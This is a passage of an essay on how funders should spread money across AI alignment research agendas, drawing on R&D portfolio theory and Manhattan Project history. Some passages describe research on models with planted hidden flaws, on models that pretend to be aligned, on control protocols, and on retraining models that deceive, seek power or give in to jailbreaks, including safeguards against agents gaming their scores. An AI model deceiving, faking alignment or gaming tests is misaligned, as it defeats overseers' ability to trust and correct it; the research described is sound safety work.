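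The best number of attempts can be far higher when each is cheap and unlikely to succeed. Thomas Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for his electric lamp's filament. In 1934 the chemical company DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon, and took five of them further. Scherer calculated the best number for attempts that cost 1,000 dollars each and have a 1 per cent chance of success, where success brings in 25,000 dollars a year for about two decades. If all the attempts have to run at once, the best number is 108, and the chance that at least one succeeds is still only about two in three.

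RAND's figure of three or four approaches therefore suits expensive projects with a fair chance of working. By this reasoning, people who think misaligned AI could be catastrophic should want to fund more agendas than that, because they place a very high value on success. But the calculation assumes the agendas fail independently.

### When the approaches share an assumption

Suppose all the approaches rest on one assumption, and there is a 0.3 chance that it is false. If so, they all fail. To keep the comparison fair, let each approach still have a 0.4 chance of success overall. Each approach must then succeed with probability 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57, when the assumption is true. The chance that at least one of n approaches works is 0.7 × (1 − 0.43ⁿ).

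| Number of approaches | Chance of success if failures are independent | Chance of success with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

Each approach is as likely to succeed as before, so a funder who examined each proposal separately would not notice the problem. But however many approaches share the assumption, the chance that at least one succeeds cannot exceed 0.70. If success is worth a hundred times the cost of an approach, it now makes sense to fund five approaches instead of eight.

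Adding a different kind of approach can be more useful than adding a better one. Suppose a funder already supports three approaches that share the assumption and has money for a fourth. Another of the same kind raises the overall chance of success from 0.64 to 0.68. An approach that does not depend on the assumption raises it to 0.72, even if its own chance of success is only 0.2, half that of each of the others. A funder who ranked proposals by their individual chances would turn it down.

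Shared assumptions also make it more attractive to try approaches one after another, because each failure is evidence about the rest. The chance that the assumption is false rises from 0.3 to 0.5 after one failure and to 0.7 after a second. The third approach's chance of success has by then fallen from 0.4 to 0.17. A manager who works in sequence can look for something different before paying for the third approach, which a manager who started all three together has already funded.

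### Cost and time

Suppose the three independent approaches from earlier, each with a 0.4 chance of success, each cost 1 unit and take three years. Running them together costs 3 units and gives the manager an answer after three years. If the manager tries them in turn, the first always costs 1 unit. The second is needed only if the first fails (probability 0.6), and the third only if both fail (probability 0.36). The average cost is therefore 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96 units, but the work could take up to nine years.

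| Schedule | Average cost | Average time | Longest time | Chance of success within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 3.00 | 3.0 years | 3 years | 0.78 |
| Two first, then one | 2.36 | 4.1 years | 6 years | 0.64 |
| One first, then two | 2.20 | 4.8 years | 6 years | 0.40 |
| One at a time | 1.96 | 5.9 years | 9 years | 0.40 |

If there is no deadline, all four schedules have the same 0.78 chance of success, so a patient manager should choose the cheapest. If the result is useless after three years, the schedules that begin with a single approach offer only a 0.40 chance, and the manager may well find it worth paying about 50% more to run all three at once.

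The schedules in the middle are often a good compromise. The one that begins with a single approach is cheaper than the one that begins with two, because an early success may save the manager the larger expense. Scherer found the same pattern with 60 approaches, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, spread over six periods. The cheapest schedule started 6 in the first period and increased the number to 17 in the last, but it cost only about 3 per cent less than starting ten in every period, so the exact schedule hardly matters. In his 2011 calculations, which also counted the cost of delay, two rounds of attempts did substantially better than one, while a third and fourth added little.

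Managers need to estimate costs, the chances of success and the losses from delay before they can choose between these schedules. In *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, Abernathy and Rosenbloom studied real projects and simulated the manager's decision on a computer to learn what information it requires. They showed that managers could collect the economic data in practice, and suggested that ignoring it was costly.

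### Learning from one attempt to the next

The calculations so far leave out one of the main advantages of working in sequence: the first attempt can show how to improve the second. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 2001) models this tradeoff for engineers testing designs. Parallel tests finish sooner, but the engineers need more of them because they cannot use one result to choose the next test. The best mix depends on how much a test costs, how long it takes and how much the engineers already know.

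Suppose, for example, that a part could have any of fifteen thicknesses, of which one is right, and each test shows whether a thickness is right, too thin or too thick. An engineer who runs one test at a time, always in the middle of the remaining range, will know the answer after at most three tests. If the engineer has to choose all the tests in advance, seven are needed, one for every second thickness. Those seven can run at once, so the parallel plan takes a third of the time but more than twice as many tests.

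This works because the engineer knows what each result means. In a new field, people may not know which facts matter. *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management* (Pich, Loch and De Meyer, 2002) distinguishes three ways to run a project, called instructionism, learning and selectionism. Under instructionism, managers plan everything in advance, including their response to each event they can foresee. Under learning, they change the plan when something unforeseen happens. Under selectionism, they launch several attempts and choose the best once they see the results.

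One of their cases is a construction team in southern California that moves earth to prepare land for houses. The team knows that the soil may be wet, and adjusts its plans when it is. But it cannot plan for everything, and has to think again when the digging uncovers prehistoric ruins or a rare species. The example of selectionism is bacteria, which cannot work out how to live in a hot sulphur vent on the sea floor but produce so many slightly different offspring that some survive there.

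Pich and colleagues advise managers to stick with one approach and learn from it when additional approaches are expensive or the result is not urgent. They recommend several independent attempts when the result is urgent and learning is slow or costly. They admit that nobody knows the precise rules for choosing. *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* (Sommer and Loch, 2004) examines the same choice for companies whose projects have many interacting parts and face events that nobody can predict.

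Managers can also run several approaches at once and let each team learn from the others. The Manhattan Project's managers went further by adding thermal diffusion late and connecting it to the other plants. Lenfle criticizes most of the literature for overlooking this possibility, because it treats the approaches as fixed at the start and covers only the choice of which to keep.

### What a parallel strategy needs

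Funding several approaches at once is a good hedge under five conditions.

- One success has to be enough. If three approaches each have a 0.4 chance and any one will do, the chance of success is 0.78. If the job needs all three, it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.06. There is some room between these cases. Scherer notes that when solutions differ in quality, a second success is not wasted, because the manager can choose the better one.

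- Managers have to be able to tell which approach has worked. Pich and colleagues recommend setting a standard in advance that the winner must reach, and stopping a project once it clearly cannot match another. They would also reward all the teams for the overall result, so that nobody has a reason to hide findings from a rival. Unreliable tests make parallel work less attractive, as Loch and colleagues found.

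- The approaches must not all fail for the same reason. Scherer warned in 1966 that when one organization runs several approaches, they tend to follow the ideas its leading scientists prefer. His example was the Air Force's early attachment to heat sinks, masses of material that absorb the heat when a warhead re-enters the atmosphere. Paying for more teams does not help much if the same few people decide what all of them should try.

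- The extra approaches have to be affordable, in people as well as money. In his comment on Klein, Scherer argued that it is often better to put the best engineers on one approach than to spread them over many. He had also seen managers overwhelmed by the number of options, which caused expensive delays. Competition could make this worse, since a company that thinks it will probably lose may move its best people to other work. Klein's reply defended his view of how uncertain development is, but did not answer these points about talent and management.

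- There has to be a deadline, or at least a high price for delay. Nelson recommended parallel work when nobody knows enough to choose with confidence and there is no time to try the alternatives in turn. If time is not very important, he wrote, managers should do more background research before they start developing anything. Such research can raise the chances of whichever approach they eventually choose. It may also reveal a false assumption that several approaches share before anyone has paid for all of them.

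## The case for funding several alignment agendas at once

A false assumption can also lead people to abandon an approach that would have worked. Ord found several cases in which a wartime bomb programme ruled out a good option because of one mistake and never went back to check. These cases support spreading alignment money over several agendas, because a funder who backs only one may have nobody in a position to notice that agenda's mistakes.

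### Errors that nobody rechecked

Britain and Germany both wrongly ruled out graphite as a moderator, while American and Soviet scientists measured it correctly. Ord thinks the measurement shouldn't have been very hard. The difficulty was realizing it needed repeating, since a team that has ruled something out has little reason to look at it again.

The Americans made their own mistake. They assumed that a uranium-235 bomb would use slow neutrons, because nuclei absorb those more readily. Such a bomb would have fizzled, because the heat would have driven the uranium atoms apart before the reaction could finish. The American programme went two years without considering fast neutrons, until the British pointed out the problem.

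| Mistaken assumption | Who made it | Who got it right | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite is a poor moderator | Britain, Germany | United States, Soviet Union | The Americans told the British; the Germans never found out |
| A uranium-235 bomb should use slow neutrons | United States | Britain, Soviet Union | The British told the Americans in 1941 |
| A reactor should mix uranium and moderator evenly | Soviet Union | United States | Soviet spies learned about Western reactors in 1943 |
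| A reactor should have uranium and moderator in layers | Germany | United States | The Germans first tried a lattice in February 1945 |

By 1941 somebody had the right answer to each of these questions. Whenever a programme corrected its mistake in time to matter, it had help from another country, through an ally or through spies.

The right answer could also be published and go unused. Soviet physicists published their graphite measurement in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Fermi kept the American measurement secret at the urging of Leo Szilard, the physicist who had first thought of the chain reaction. So independent teams have to read each other's work and test it by different means. If impurities misled both the British and the Germans, another team with similar graphite would have agreed with them and made everyone more confident in the wrong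 answer.

Ord has the same worry about safety calculations that no outsider checks. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working with Oppenheimer, noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might in theory start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Further calculations convinced the group, correctly, that this couldn't happen, but wartime secrecy ruled out external review. In 1954, however, Los Alamos scientists wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would add nothing to a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. It added more energy than the isotope they were counting on, and the explosion was three times as powerful as predicted. Ord suggests that a separate team should have studied the danger to the atmosphere, to see whether it reached the same answer for the same reasons.

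Alignment researchers make assumptions that other teams could recheck in this way. Debate, for example, depends on the truth being easier to argue for than a falsehood. People who have spent years on debate can test this assumption themselves, but a team with another agenda has less to lose if it is false. This takes Ord's argument further than he does. He offers the bomb's history as a source of hints for people developing AI and other powerful technologies, and warns that the next case may go differently.

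A funder could get some of the same benefit by backing one agenda and paying critics to attack it. But critics can only show that the agenda fails. If it does, somebody needs to be working on an alternative already.

### Choosing without a reliable ranking

Several other countries knew only some of the ways to make a bomb, but the Americans knew them all and, Ord writes, repeatedly pursued all of them instead of concentrating on the most promising and keeping the rest as fallbacks. This slightly overstates it, because the managers cancelled the centrifuge in 1942 and left thermal diffusion to the Navy until 1944. Ord counts giving up on the centrifuge as one of their few mistakes.

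He thinks this breadth was possible because the budget was fairly loose and because the uranium work involved so much slow processing that scientists could often be spared for plutonium. Alignment may have fewer researchers to spare, since its agendas need them throughout.

Funders have reason to follow the Manhattan Project's example and back several alignment agendas at once, because nobody can say with confidence which will work. In 1942 American experts on uranium enrichment changed their favourite method within weeks, even though they could build test equipment and measure the results. Alignment funders have less to go on, because they want methods that will work on systems far more capable than any that exist, and success on today's models is only partial evidence of that.

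The other reason to fund several agendas at once is time. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, explains its hurry in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The head of its work in these fields thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and notes that organizations take time to hire, plan and grow, however much money they have. That makes it risky to try agendas one after another. If the first takes three years to fail and assembling a team for the second then takes two more, almost no work on the second will have been done by the end of year five.

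Supporters of neglected agendas also argue that many ideas, each unlikely to succeed, can together have a good chance of producing a success. Most alignment researchers work on a small number of approaches, which may not be the best available. Other ideas receive little attention, such as modelling AI systems on the way human brains produce empathy, or training them on recorded brain activity instead of written ratings. If 100 such ideas each had a 1 per cent chance of proving crucial, and those chances were independent, the probability that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 1,000 ideas it is over 99 per cent.

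The arithmetic is right, and it resembles Scherer's calculation that the best number of cheap long shots can be more than a hundred. But nobody has measured the 1 per cent chance of success it assumes. If the true figure is 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one of 100 ideas succeeds is less than 10 per cent. We can't get the figure from the wartime record either. Plutonium began as an afterthought and implosion as a small backup, but people remember these two neglected ideas because they worked. The arithmetic shows why a funder should not dismiss a neglected idea merely for being unlikely to succeed, but it gives little guidance on how many to fund.

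### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the clearest example of a fund designed for breadth. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its partners include governments, charities and several AI companies. By February 2026 they had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. In its first round, the fund gave more than 60 projects grants of £50,000 to £1 million each, averaging roughly £450,000. Recipients could also get computing resources and advice from AISI's researchers.

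The Alignment Project said its list of research areas deliberately focused on work it thought the AI safety community underrated. It arranged the list by academic discipline so that an economist or a cognitive scientist could go straight to the questions that suited them. Some areas, especially debate and related methods of supervising AI systems, had far more detail than others. The organizers explained that this mostly reflected what their own team had worked on and should not be read as a ranking.

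AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It judged each on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. It then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The 60 winners came from 8 countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. They work in fields that include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

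AISI picked out three projects to illustrate the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system also keeps track of where its information came from and how far to trust it.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI systems. They are studying how a system's behaviour adapts to its users over time, and whether designers could influence that behaviour by choosing what the system remembers and forgets.
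- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Current optimizers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. The behaviour of the Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, and the team wants to find out whether this lets developers steer training towards safer solutions.

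One laboratory seems unlikely to think of all three. They start from different theories and would probably fail for different reasons, though confirming that would require a closer look at their assumptions.

AISI still had to rank the proposals, and funded about one in thirteen. So the claim that nobody can rank the agendas must mean that nobody can rank them well enough to choose just one. AISI's five published criteria are also for judging each proposal on its own merits. A funder who wanted a hedge would also want to know whether a proposal would still work if the others failed. Innovation is the closest criterion to this, but an innovative project can depend on the same assumption as a conventional one.

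The people who run a fund also have preferences. Two of the Alignment Project's expert advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praise it for supporting approaches that seek provable guarantees. Bengio is another adviser. In a field this small, it is hard to separate the people who judge research from those who do it, and Scherer's warning about organizations that follow the ideas of their leading scientists could apply here.

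### What companies and philanthropists want from diversity

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains why the company is contributing to the fund. OpenAI says its internal work concentrates on methods that can keep pace with more capable models, and that companies like itself are well placed to do research that needs those models and a lot of computing power. It wants outsiders to test different assumptions and explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. It calls for some of this research to be "uncorrelated", so that it would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working as AI advances. OpenAI says it does not yet know which approaches will last.

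This is close to the theoretical argument for a hedge. OpenAI relies mainly on its own methods, and the outside research is insurance against their failure. OpenAI's money increased the number of projects, but AISI chose which ones to fund. That helps with independence, since a company that chose its own backup might choose something too similar to what it was already doing.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes a different argument for what the company calls a portfolio approach. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was unsure how hard alignment would turn out to be, so it planned for three cases:

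- In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. Further alignment work mostly helps people benefit from AI sooner.
- In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible but a large research effort can prevent it. If the problem is only moderately hard, improving techniques such as Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of learning from AI feedback, may do a lot. If it is harder, the best bet may be mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model computes its answers.
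- In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can make very advanced AI safe. The useful thing to do then is to collect evidence of this and persuade the world not to build it.

In the intermediate scenarios, Constitutional AI and interpretability come fairly close to being parallel approaches, since one may be enough if the other proves too weak. In the pessimistic scenarios, every technique fails, so adding more gives no protection, but research showing that they have failed is still valuable. Anthropic therefore wanted better ways to measure how safe a system is as well as to make it safe. A well-supported finding that alignment is impossible could prevent a disaster, whereas the wartime routes would have been worthless if a bomb had proved impossible.

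Anthropic also warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. This is a serious problem for a funder who plans to start with many agendas and narrow the list, because the easy methods would do well in early tests and the funder might drop the harder ones shortly before they were needed.

In 2025, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about 40 million dollars across 21 research areas in its *Request for Proposals*. It named eight of them as favourites and set a high bar for three. One of the three was for entirely new ways of aligning AI systems much more capable than people. Open Philanthropy thought it quite possible that no approach then under discussion would be sufficient for such systems, yet it encouraged applicants to choose other topics if they could.

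That is an odd choice for someone who wants a hedge, because a new approach is most valuable when the existing ones might all fail. There may have been good practical reasons for it, since proposals for an entirely new agenda are hard to assess. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew, but favouring familiar areas also makes it harder for neglected ones to get funding.

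The request was better suited to rechecking assumptions. Four of the eight favourites involved trying to break safety methods or replacing ones that had broken. In one kind of study, researchers plant a hidden flaw in a model that has had safety training, then test whether standard alignment techniques can find or remove it. In other studies, one team builds protections against a misbehaving AI system while a second team tries to defeat those protections.

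Since then Coefficient Giving has moved towards larger bets. It expects to commit over 1 billion dollars to AI safety work in 2026. That is more than half of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s estimated total for the funders it lists, although many of the Bulletin's figures are guesses. Coefficient Giving says it wants to give generously to the teams it believes in, and that not every organization or idea should grow. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, which may help unusual ideas because a proposal has to convince fewer people. But when most of the money comes from one organization, its staff's shared opinions can shape the whole field.

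### A hedge or broad research funding?

The three projects that AISI described don't meet Abernathy and Rosenbloom's definition, which requires that success in any one approach be enough. If the Stanford project succeeded completely, developers could predict where training would lead, but they would still have to find out which results were safe. If the economists succeeded, there would be better rules for AI systems in use, but developers would still need a safe system to deploy. Scientist AI comes closest to being enough on its own, at least for people who need explanations and answers but not a system that acts for them.

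Coefficient Giving often aims instead to fill gaps. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* estimates that perhaps most of the activities that would help have no significant project behind them, "let alone multiple". Its examples include policy work and computer security. Funding one team to do work that nobody is doing is sensible, but hedging against that team's failure would require at least two teams.

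Hits-based giving is another strategy that resembles hedging. EA Funds, a grant-making organization, is using it for a new fund for work on transformative AI, and expects most grants to achieve little and a few great successes to justify the rest. Suppose a funder makes ten grants, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. On average, one will succeed, whether the projects are independent or all depend on the same idea. But the chance that all ten fail is about 35 per cent if they are independent and 90 per cent if they all succeed or fail together. That difference matters to a funder trying to avoid a catastrophe, though not to one who cares only about the average.

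OpenAI's contribution looks more like a hedge, because the outside research is supposed to be useful if the company's own methods fail. But a backup has to be ready to take over. Los Alamos could switch to implosion quickly in 1944 because a small group was already working on it. A grant of a few hundred thousand pounds may give an alternative agenda a similar start, but somebody has to be prepared to expand the research quickly.

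In February 2026 AISI said that applications for a second round would open that summer. By August the Alignment Project's website said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. The project's public description mentions possible future funding for larger projects, but gives no procedure for comparing the first 60 projects, ending some and expanding others. AISI chose carefully among proposals, but Klein's advice was to choose again once early work had shown which designs were promising.

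Coefficient Giving does increase funding for work it thinks is succeeding. It recently approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for studying models that only pretend to be aligned and ways to restrain models that can't be trusted. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, that is more than four times the Alignment Project's entire first round. Resolution brings together researchers from Timaeus, which applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment, and from the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. They are betting that a better theory of alignment will let AI systems automate more of the research.

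Some of the people behind the broadest alignment fund are now working on one very large bet. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, expansion is conditional, with $52 million of the grant depending on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Those are sensible checks on whether the organization can use the money, but they don't test whether its approach to alignment is working. The Manhattan Project's managers also expanded before they had proof, but they could at least measure what the plants produced.

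Techniques that attempt the same task can be compared directly more easily. Open Philanthropy asked for interpretability benchmarks built from standard problems that any good method should be able to solve. It also noted that researchers had found few cases in which looking inside a model worked better than studying its behaviour. A funder can use findings like that to decide which method to expand and which to drop, much as DuPont chose between rival ways of extracting plutonium. Alignment funders could now hedge between such techniques in the strict sense, by paying two teams to detect the same hidden flaw by different methods and agreeing beforehand on what would count as finding it.

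## The objection that alignment has no shared success criterion

Alignment researchers have not agreed on what would count as success for a whole agenda, and some think the field needs to before anyone funds a crash programme. Agreement is possible on narrower tasks, as when two teams looking for the same hidden flaw decide beforehand what counts as finding it.

### Agreeing on the problem first

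In the project van Merwijk imagined, the managers and scientists all accept that AI will soon be dangerous unless somebody works out how to build it safely, and they start with a fairly small set of concepts, theories and tools that gives them a rough plan. He thought the field lacked both in 2022. Without such a plan, he doubted that even 40 of the best AI scientists, well funded and highly motivated, could solve the problem in a few years, partly because conceptual progress is hard to divide among many people. Although Groves could double Y-12 by ordering more racetracks, a funder who hires twice as many theorists won't necessarily get a clear account of the problem in half the time.

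Van Merwijk therefore wanted researchers to prepare for a large project. Some would make the danger clearer, so that a future team would begin with a shared view of it. Others would narrow the possible plans to one that the team could develop quickly. This resembles Nelson's advice to do more background research before development when time allows. But there may not be much time, and van Merwijk's own scenario leaves only months or years once the project begins.

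Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organizations, also think most agendas would leave the problem unsolved even if they succeeded on their own terms. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that nearly everyone who works on alignment full-time makes unrealistically optimistic assumptions, for example that alignment will generalize as well as capabilities do. That assumption could easily be false, because training might teach a system to plan well in any situation but to be honest only in situations like those it met in training. Research that relies on the assumption could produce excellent results and still not help with the systems that matter.

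Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, also thinks that most plans miss the hard part, and he doubts that officials could tell. He expects each team to offer a different kind of evidence. One will report how rarely its model uses bad language, and another will report that its model failed a test of its ability to deceive people. A third will plan to have AI systems do the alignment research, and a fourth will rely on AI systems to report each other's misbehaviour. An official deciding which teams could go ahead, and how far, would have no common measure for comparing them.

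Bensinger still supported funding research before the field reached agreement. He said MIRI needed people with new ideas more than anything else, and would consider it crazy not to fund anyone whose ideas had "a shred of hope". He wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, so that much of the field could then move to the most productive one. He also preferred an idea that was unlikely to work but would really help if it did over a likelier one that depended on a convenient assumption.

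This is a broad parallel strategy. It lets funders start before the field agrees on what counts as success, since they only have to judge whether an idea addresses the hard part of the problem. But the second half of the plan still needs a success criterion, because somebody has to recognize which ideas have worked. The first half also needs a good deal of agreement, because a funder who doesn't share MIRI's view of the hard part will find different ideas promising.

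Even people close to MIRI disagree about the target. MIRI planned to start with a limited AI system that could safely carry out a few important tasks, and to build a system that works out what humanity would want on reflection much later. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested that the second might be easier. She argued that what an agent wants may have a short mathematical description, whereas an instruction to do a task "without undesirable side effects" is much more complex than it looks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, thought the second was far more difficult, because the people who judge a system's behaviour during training can be wrong or be deceived by it. Two agendas with these targets could both succeed without being substitutes for each other.

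In 2017, MIRI proposed that developers should be able to explain what problem each part of a system is working on, and to state and check every basic assumption in their argument that the system is safe, much as designers of secure software do. This standard would let outsiders compare very different agendas, but it is so demanding that a funder who applied it today would probably have to reject them all, including any that would work.

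### What the wartime managers could measure

American officials in 1941 also had to judge claims they couldn't check. The physicists who told Bush that a bomb was possible wanted him to pay for their research. He had engineers added to the review committee, but they refused to estimate the time or cost because there was too little data. Compton then suggested that it would take three to five years and cost some hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody objected.

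The science was less settled than it looks now. Smyth, quoted by Lenfle, wrote that the main facts about fission were known by 1940, but that equally able physicists often made conflicting predictions and the subject was in many ways more an art than a science. So the wartime programme began without agreement on how to make a bomb, but with agreement on what a plant had to deliver, which is much easier to reach.

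Every enrichment plant delivered uranium, and chemists could weigh it and measure its share of uranium-235. By February 1944, Y-12 had made 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12 per cent, which contained 24 grams of uranium-235. Another plant's 400 grams at 6 per cent would have contained the same amount in a less useful form. Managers could compare the plants' output without settling which method was better in principle. They could also compare uranium with plutonium by dividing each plant's monthly output by the amount that one bomb needed.

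That last figure was uncertain by a factor of ten at first, but everybody knew which measurements would improve it.

Good measurements misled Los Alamos about the plutonium gun. The design looked workable until 1944 because scientists had measured cyclotron samples, which differed from the plutonium that Hanford would make. Alignment researchers face a similar problem when they test a method on today's models to learn about much more capable ones. Los Alamos, however, received a representative sample a year before it needed a bomb.

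Alignment agendas don't produce a common output that researchers could measure. Researchers can test debate, interpretability and Scientist AI, but a good result for one is little help in comparing it with the others.

### How a bad test changes the hedge

Suppose a funder supports three agendas, each with an independent 40 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 78 per cent. But if nobody can tell which, developers can only pick one at random. Their pick has a 40 per cent chance of working however many agendas the funder paid for, so all the money spent after the first agenda is wasted.

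Now suppose a test passes 90 per cent of agendas that work and 30 per cent of those that do not. Developers deploy an agenda that passes, choosing at random if several do. With a single agenda, the chance that it works and passes is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the chance that it does not work but still passes is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. In the remaining 46 per cent of cases it does not pass, and developers deploy nothing.

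With three agendas, the chance that none passes is 0.46³, or about 0.10, so developers deploy something about 90 per cent of the time. An agenda that has passed is twice as likely to work as not, because the chance that an agenda passes and works (0.36) is twice the chance that it passes and doesn't work (0.18). The chance of deploying a working agenda is therefore about 0.60, and the chance of deploying one that doesn't work is about 0.30.

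| Agendas funded | Working agenda deployed, with a perfect test | Working agenda deployed, with the unreliable test | Failing agenda deployed, with the unreliable test | Nothing deployed, with the unreliable test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.33 | less than 0.01 |

Funding more agendas raises the chance of success and the chance of a bad deployment in the same proportion. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failing agenda does once people rely on it. If that harm is less than twice the benefit of a working agenda, with both measured against deploying nothing, each extra agenda helps, leaving aside its cost. If the harm is greater, developers should not deploy anything on the basis of this test, and funding more agendas only makes it more likely that a bad one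 passes.

The wartime managers had much less to fear from a false pass. A route that failed left them with less metal than they had hoped. An alignment agenda that fails after passing its test leaves people relying on an unsafe system they believe is safe. Anyone who thinks the result could be a catastrophe should put the harm of a false pass at far more than twice the benefit.

Improving the test helps more than adding agendas. If the test passed only 5 per cent of failing agendas instead of 30, a funder with three agendas would have a 0.71 chance of a working deployment and a 0.06 chance of a failing one. Eight agendas with the original test would do worse on both measures. Adding a second test no better than the first would also help, if the two tests' errors were independent. If developers deployed only agendas that passed both, a funder with three agendas would have a 0.65 chance of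 a working deployment and a 0.11 chance of a failing one.

People who want agreement on a success criterion first have an important point, but the calculation requires only a test that bad agendas usually fail, not a full theory of alignment. How close researchers are to having such a test depends on what they want to test for.

### Scoring many methods on one task

Researchers have usable tests for particular kinds of misbehaviour in today's models. In 2026 several groups compared many methods on a single task, with AI systems doing much of the research. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that retrains models to reduce faults such as political bias, and it beat simpler methods on tests aimed at those faults. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents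 outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents that work as a possible way for alignment research to keep up with improving models.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) extended the approach to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training), inventing facts, seeking power and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model to misbehave less. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It could see what the other four had tried, and it kept testing methods for up to 48 hours.

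The score came from three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. A method that raised the score from 60 to 90 out of 100, for example, closed 30 of the 40 missing points, or 75 per cent. They then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the figures together and takes a root, so that an agent could not win by fixing only the easy cases. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53 per cent but a geometric mean of zero.

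Chen and colleagues also tried to stop the agents from gaming the test. For each failure, they kept one benchmark secret. They disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and they forbade the agents to copy good behaviour from a stronger model. Another copy of Claude read each method's code before the code could run.

The methods worked on all ten failures. The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. The best-scoring method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark, and the chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They reduced almost every failure in Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out misbehaviour. When agents optimized for one benchmark, their results did not carry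 over, so using several tests helped.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the best of Claude's many attempts closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the human ideas averaged 20 per cent. Anthropic says that method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead than the one over the human average.

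The contest was also uneven. Each person had up to eight hours to write down one idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents could try repeatedly. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard it as a direct comparison, and that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods each received a score with a typical random error of 3 points, the highest scorer would look about 8 points better than it was. A funder who picks the top scorer from a long list of agendas would overestimate it for the same reason, and the error would grow with the length of the list.

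Another result relevant to hedging between researchers comes from Chen and colleagues, who gave 30 runs a human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents different human ideas did not help either. The starting point may matter little when there is a reliable score and each attempt takes half an hour, but most alignment agendas have neither advantage.

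The study resembles the wartime situation more closely than anything else in alignment research. Every method produced the same thing, a retrained model, and the study scored all the models on the same benchmarks. A funder with such scores could start many methods, drop the weak ones within days and put the money into the rest, as Klein advised.

### What the scores leave out

An agenda that doesn't produce a retrained model gets no score. Of the three projects AISI highlighted from the Alignment Project, only the Stanford work on training procedures could easily get one, and even its hoped-for benefit is predictability, which none of the benchmarks measures. If funders relied on these scores, they would drift towards funding quick changes to existing models, because those are what the scores can compare.

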